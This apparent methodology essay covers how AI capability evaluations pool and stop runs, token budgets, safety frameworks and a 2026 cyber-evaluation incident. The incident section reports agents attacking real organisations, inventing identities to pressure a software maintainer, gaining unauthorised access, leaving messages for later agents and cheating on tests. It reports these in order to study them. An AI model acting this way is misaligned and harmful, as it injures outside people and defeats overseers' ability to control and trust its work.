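As a simplified example, suppose a model has failed every attempt at one task, and the evaluator started with no view about its success rate. After 68 failures, the 97% interval for that rate runs from zero to just under 5%, which would satisfy the ordinary rule. But a model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 50% chance of failing 68 times in a row. The stricter rule requires 348 failures, which reduces the chance of missing such a model to about 3%. Few evaluators can afford 348 long agent runs on one task, so for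 expensive tasks the safeguard will usually require running the whole planned sample.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings on public benchmarks, with about 2,000 planned trials in each. The tests covered three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. The software completed every trial but recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the early estimate with the full result. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early estimates differed from the full results by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

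These results do not test the safeguard for rare successes, because the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch examined it separately. The benchmarks were also much cheaper to run than agent tasks, with ten planned attempts per item. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that smaller evaluations may save a lower share of their trials, though each trial saved may be worth more.

A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In simulations with moderately varied tasks, intervals that should have contained it 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule if the statistical model is right, so Bayesian methods have no counterpart to METR's correction for repeated checks. An evaluator whose estimate is near a policy threshold would want a margin in case the statistical model is wrong.

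### Precise estimates at a budget that is too small

Optstop sets only the number of runs, not the length of each run. In Pilditch's own experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a limit of 50, 500 or 5,000 output tokens on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, and its score rose with each increase in the limit. Optstop would still have stopped early at all three limits, because each score was precise for its own limit.

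The largest reduction in trials, 97.3%, came from one of the tests with a 50-token limit. After 54 of 2,000 trials, the tool had a precise estimate of how well the model writes within that limit, which allows very little text. Low scores tend to be consistent, so a limit that cuts off nearly every run can make an evaluation look finished sooner.

Evaluators can use the tool better by treating each token budget as a separate group. They would then see how the score changes with the budget, with a known precision at each point. They could also spend the savings on longer runs. An evaluator who needs only a fifth of the planned runs can give each one five times as many tokens for the same money.

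Some token budgets are too small to be informative. Under the rough relationship between human time and tokens described earlier, a 20-hour task might need at least 25 million tokens. If a threshold concerns tasks of that length, failures at 10 million tokens provide almost no evidence about it, however many there are. An evaluator could set a minimum budget based on the known successes that used the fewest tokens on comparable tasks, then test above it, because success rates often keep rising with the budget.

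Pilditch's method requires evaluators to present tasks in random order, so that the early tasks are not unusually easy or hard. But when many agent runs start together, successes often finish first, while failures continue until they reach the cap. An estimate updated whenever a run finishes would therefore include too many successes at first. To avoid this, the evaluator could wait for each randomly chosen batch to finish before deciding whether to continue.

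### Company frameworks and system cards

A pooling rule is useful only if the threshold is clear enough to compare with the pooled result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

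The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, was 17%. Even a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 39%, the lowest such score among the four areas assessed. Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

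If a threshold refers to "severe" risk, a success rate of 30% or 50% could be judged to fall above or below it. A company can therefore choose a pooling rule after seeing the results without openly breaking its policy. The scores are limited as evidence because they measure what companies had written down in 2025, and an evaluation team may be more careful than its employer's policy requires.

California's SB-53 gives companies mixed incentives to be specific about elicitation. It requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that commits to an exact budget and counting rule may be easier to fine than one that promises "appropriate" elicitation.

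System cards disclose some counting rules, which differ between companies. OpenAI counted detected refusals as successes for GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for the model with its safeguards unless otherwise noted. A refusal can therefore raise OpenAI's score and lower Anthropic's. Anyone comparing the scores also needs the number of refusals.

### Cyber evaluations halted in summer 2026

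On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the evaluation's runs within an hour of the alert.

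The evaluation included 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

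Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports similar cases from the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. These runs would hardly change an average over the whole set, but they could matter a great deal for the tasks and models involved.

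When an evaluator ends a run because the agent has attacked a real target, the stop is informative, but the direction of the resulting bias is uncertain. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push agents to break rules, and some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. This suggests that the affected agents were stuck. But some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed, and such persistence might also have helped them solve the task.

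When AISI ended a run only because of what another agent had done, the alert had nothing to do with that run's own progress, so it resembles a server crash. The Kaplan–Meier method can handle such runs. A report that lists every stopped run as "terminated" would not distinguish them from runs stopped because of what their own agent did.

The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. If one of those agents had then solved the task, its success would have depended partly on an earlier run. All the usual pooling rules, including those in optstop, treat runs as separate attempts, and none can correct for this influence.

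### Why the later tests are not more of the same

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs the tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and, briefly, its own.

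Combining runs from before and after a pause gives an evaluator a larger sample, but it can mix runs made under different conditions. Suppose a model made 40 runs with open internet access before a pause. It succeeded in 16, and the evaluator halted 8. After the pause it made 60 runs offline, succeeding in 12, and a monitor halted 6.

| Set of runs | Successes | Halted | Success rate if halted runs count as failures | Upper bound |
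|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | 16 of 40 | 8 | 40% | 60% |
| Offline | 12 of 60 | 6 | 20% | 30% |
| Both together | 28 of 100 | 14 | 28% | 42% |

The pooled 28% describes neither condition, and it depends on how many runs the evaluator made in each. Another 100 offline runs with the same 20% success rate would lower it to 24%, even though the model hadn't changed. If the threshold were 50%, even the pooled upper bound would fall below it, while the open-internet runs alone would not settle whether the model reaches it.

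Internet access is part of elicitation effort because agents use it to download tools and look up information. A real attacker would have it, but the offline result applies to an attacker who doesn't, and most cyber thresholds are not about that attacker. If AISI also corrected the faulty prompts, the later runs might be easier in one respect and harder in another, and it would be hard to separate the two effects.

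The new safeguards also create informative stopping. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a classifier that ends a task when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier is a sensible protection, but a capable agent may probe more than a weak one, so it could end the runs that would have been most informative. Evaluators should count these endings separately from crashes and exhausted budgets.

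An evaluator could link the old and new results by running harmless tasks under both conditions and measuring how much internet access helps. That difference may not carry over to the dangerous tasks, which could depend more on outside tools. A simulated internet is more promising, because the agent can carry out an attack without harming anyone and the run can finish. AISI took a similar approach in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in simulations.

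### How bias and delay add up

A pause can also delay a threshold estimate. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) used a simulation in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* to study how testing can fail to give early warning. They distinguish bias in the estimate of danger from a lag in noticing that a model has crossed a threshold. Either can leave a policy tied to that threshold inactive when it should already apply.

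The two problems add up. Suppose capability doubles every $D$ months, the test measures only a fraction $f$ of it, and the next test comes $I$ months after the measured level crosses the threshold. The total delay is

$$D\log_2\frac1f+I.$$

If cyber horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a tight token cap that halves the measured horizon would by itself delay detection by 4.7 months. With a test every three months, the delay can reach 7.7 months, and a badly timed two-month pause can extend it to 9.7 months. The horizon would grow by about a third during the pause.

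These figures are based on steady growth and a constant bias, but the bias may be growing, since newer models gain more from larger budgets. The pauses in 2026 may still have been justified, because the tests had begun to endanger people outside the laboratory.

### Reporting one evaluation

A report can show most of these problems by counting how many runs ended in each way. The following invented evaluation has 100 attempts at one task, a cap of 50 million tokens per run and a policy threshold of 50% success within that cap.

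| How the run ended | Runs | What else to report |
|---|---|---|
| Success by permitted means | 36 | Tokens used when the agent succeeded |
| Reached the cap | 24 | Whether successes were still appearing near the cap |
| Gave up | 12 | Whether the software prompted the agent to continue |
| Refused | 10 | The step it refused, and which safeguards were on |
| Server fault | 8 | Whether the evaluator reran the attempt |
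| Halted by a monitor | 6 | What the agent had done |
| Disqualified for cheating | 4 | The evidence, and the route the agent used |

The last row will seldom be empty in cyber tests, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Some rules also depend on when each run ended. For simplicity, suppose that 20 of the successes came before 10 million tokens and 16 came later, and that all 40 early stops happened at 10 million. That leaves 40 runs, of which 16 succeed and 24 reach the cap. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which treats all 40 early stops as censored, is $1-0.8\times\frac{24}{40}$, or 52%. The Aalen–Johansen estimate treats only the 8 server faults as censored and the other 32 early stops as competing events, which gives $0.2+0.8\times\frac{48}{80}\times\frac{16}{40}$, or 39.2%.

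| Pooling rule | Estimate | Verdict at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every run without a permitted success is a failure | 36% | Below |
| Aalen–Johansen, with only server faults censored | 39.2% | Below |
| Refusals count as successes | 46% | Below |
| Kaplan–Meier, with all early stops censored | 52% | Reached |
| Early stops excluded | 60% | Reached |
| Refusals, giving up and server faults count as successes, as METR's 2024 guidelines allow | 66% | Reached |
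| Bounds | 36% to 76% | Undecided |

The usual 95% confidence interval around the 36% runs from about 27% to 46%, so a report that gave only that result would seem to rule out the threshold. With both tables, readers can see that the conclusion depends on the 40 early stops, and that 14 successes among them would be enough to raise the rate to 50%.

These figures apply to a cap of 50 million tokens. With a cap of 100 million, the 24 runs that stopped at 50 million would also count as unfinished, and the upper bound would rise to 100%.
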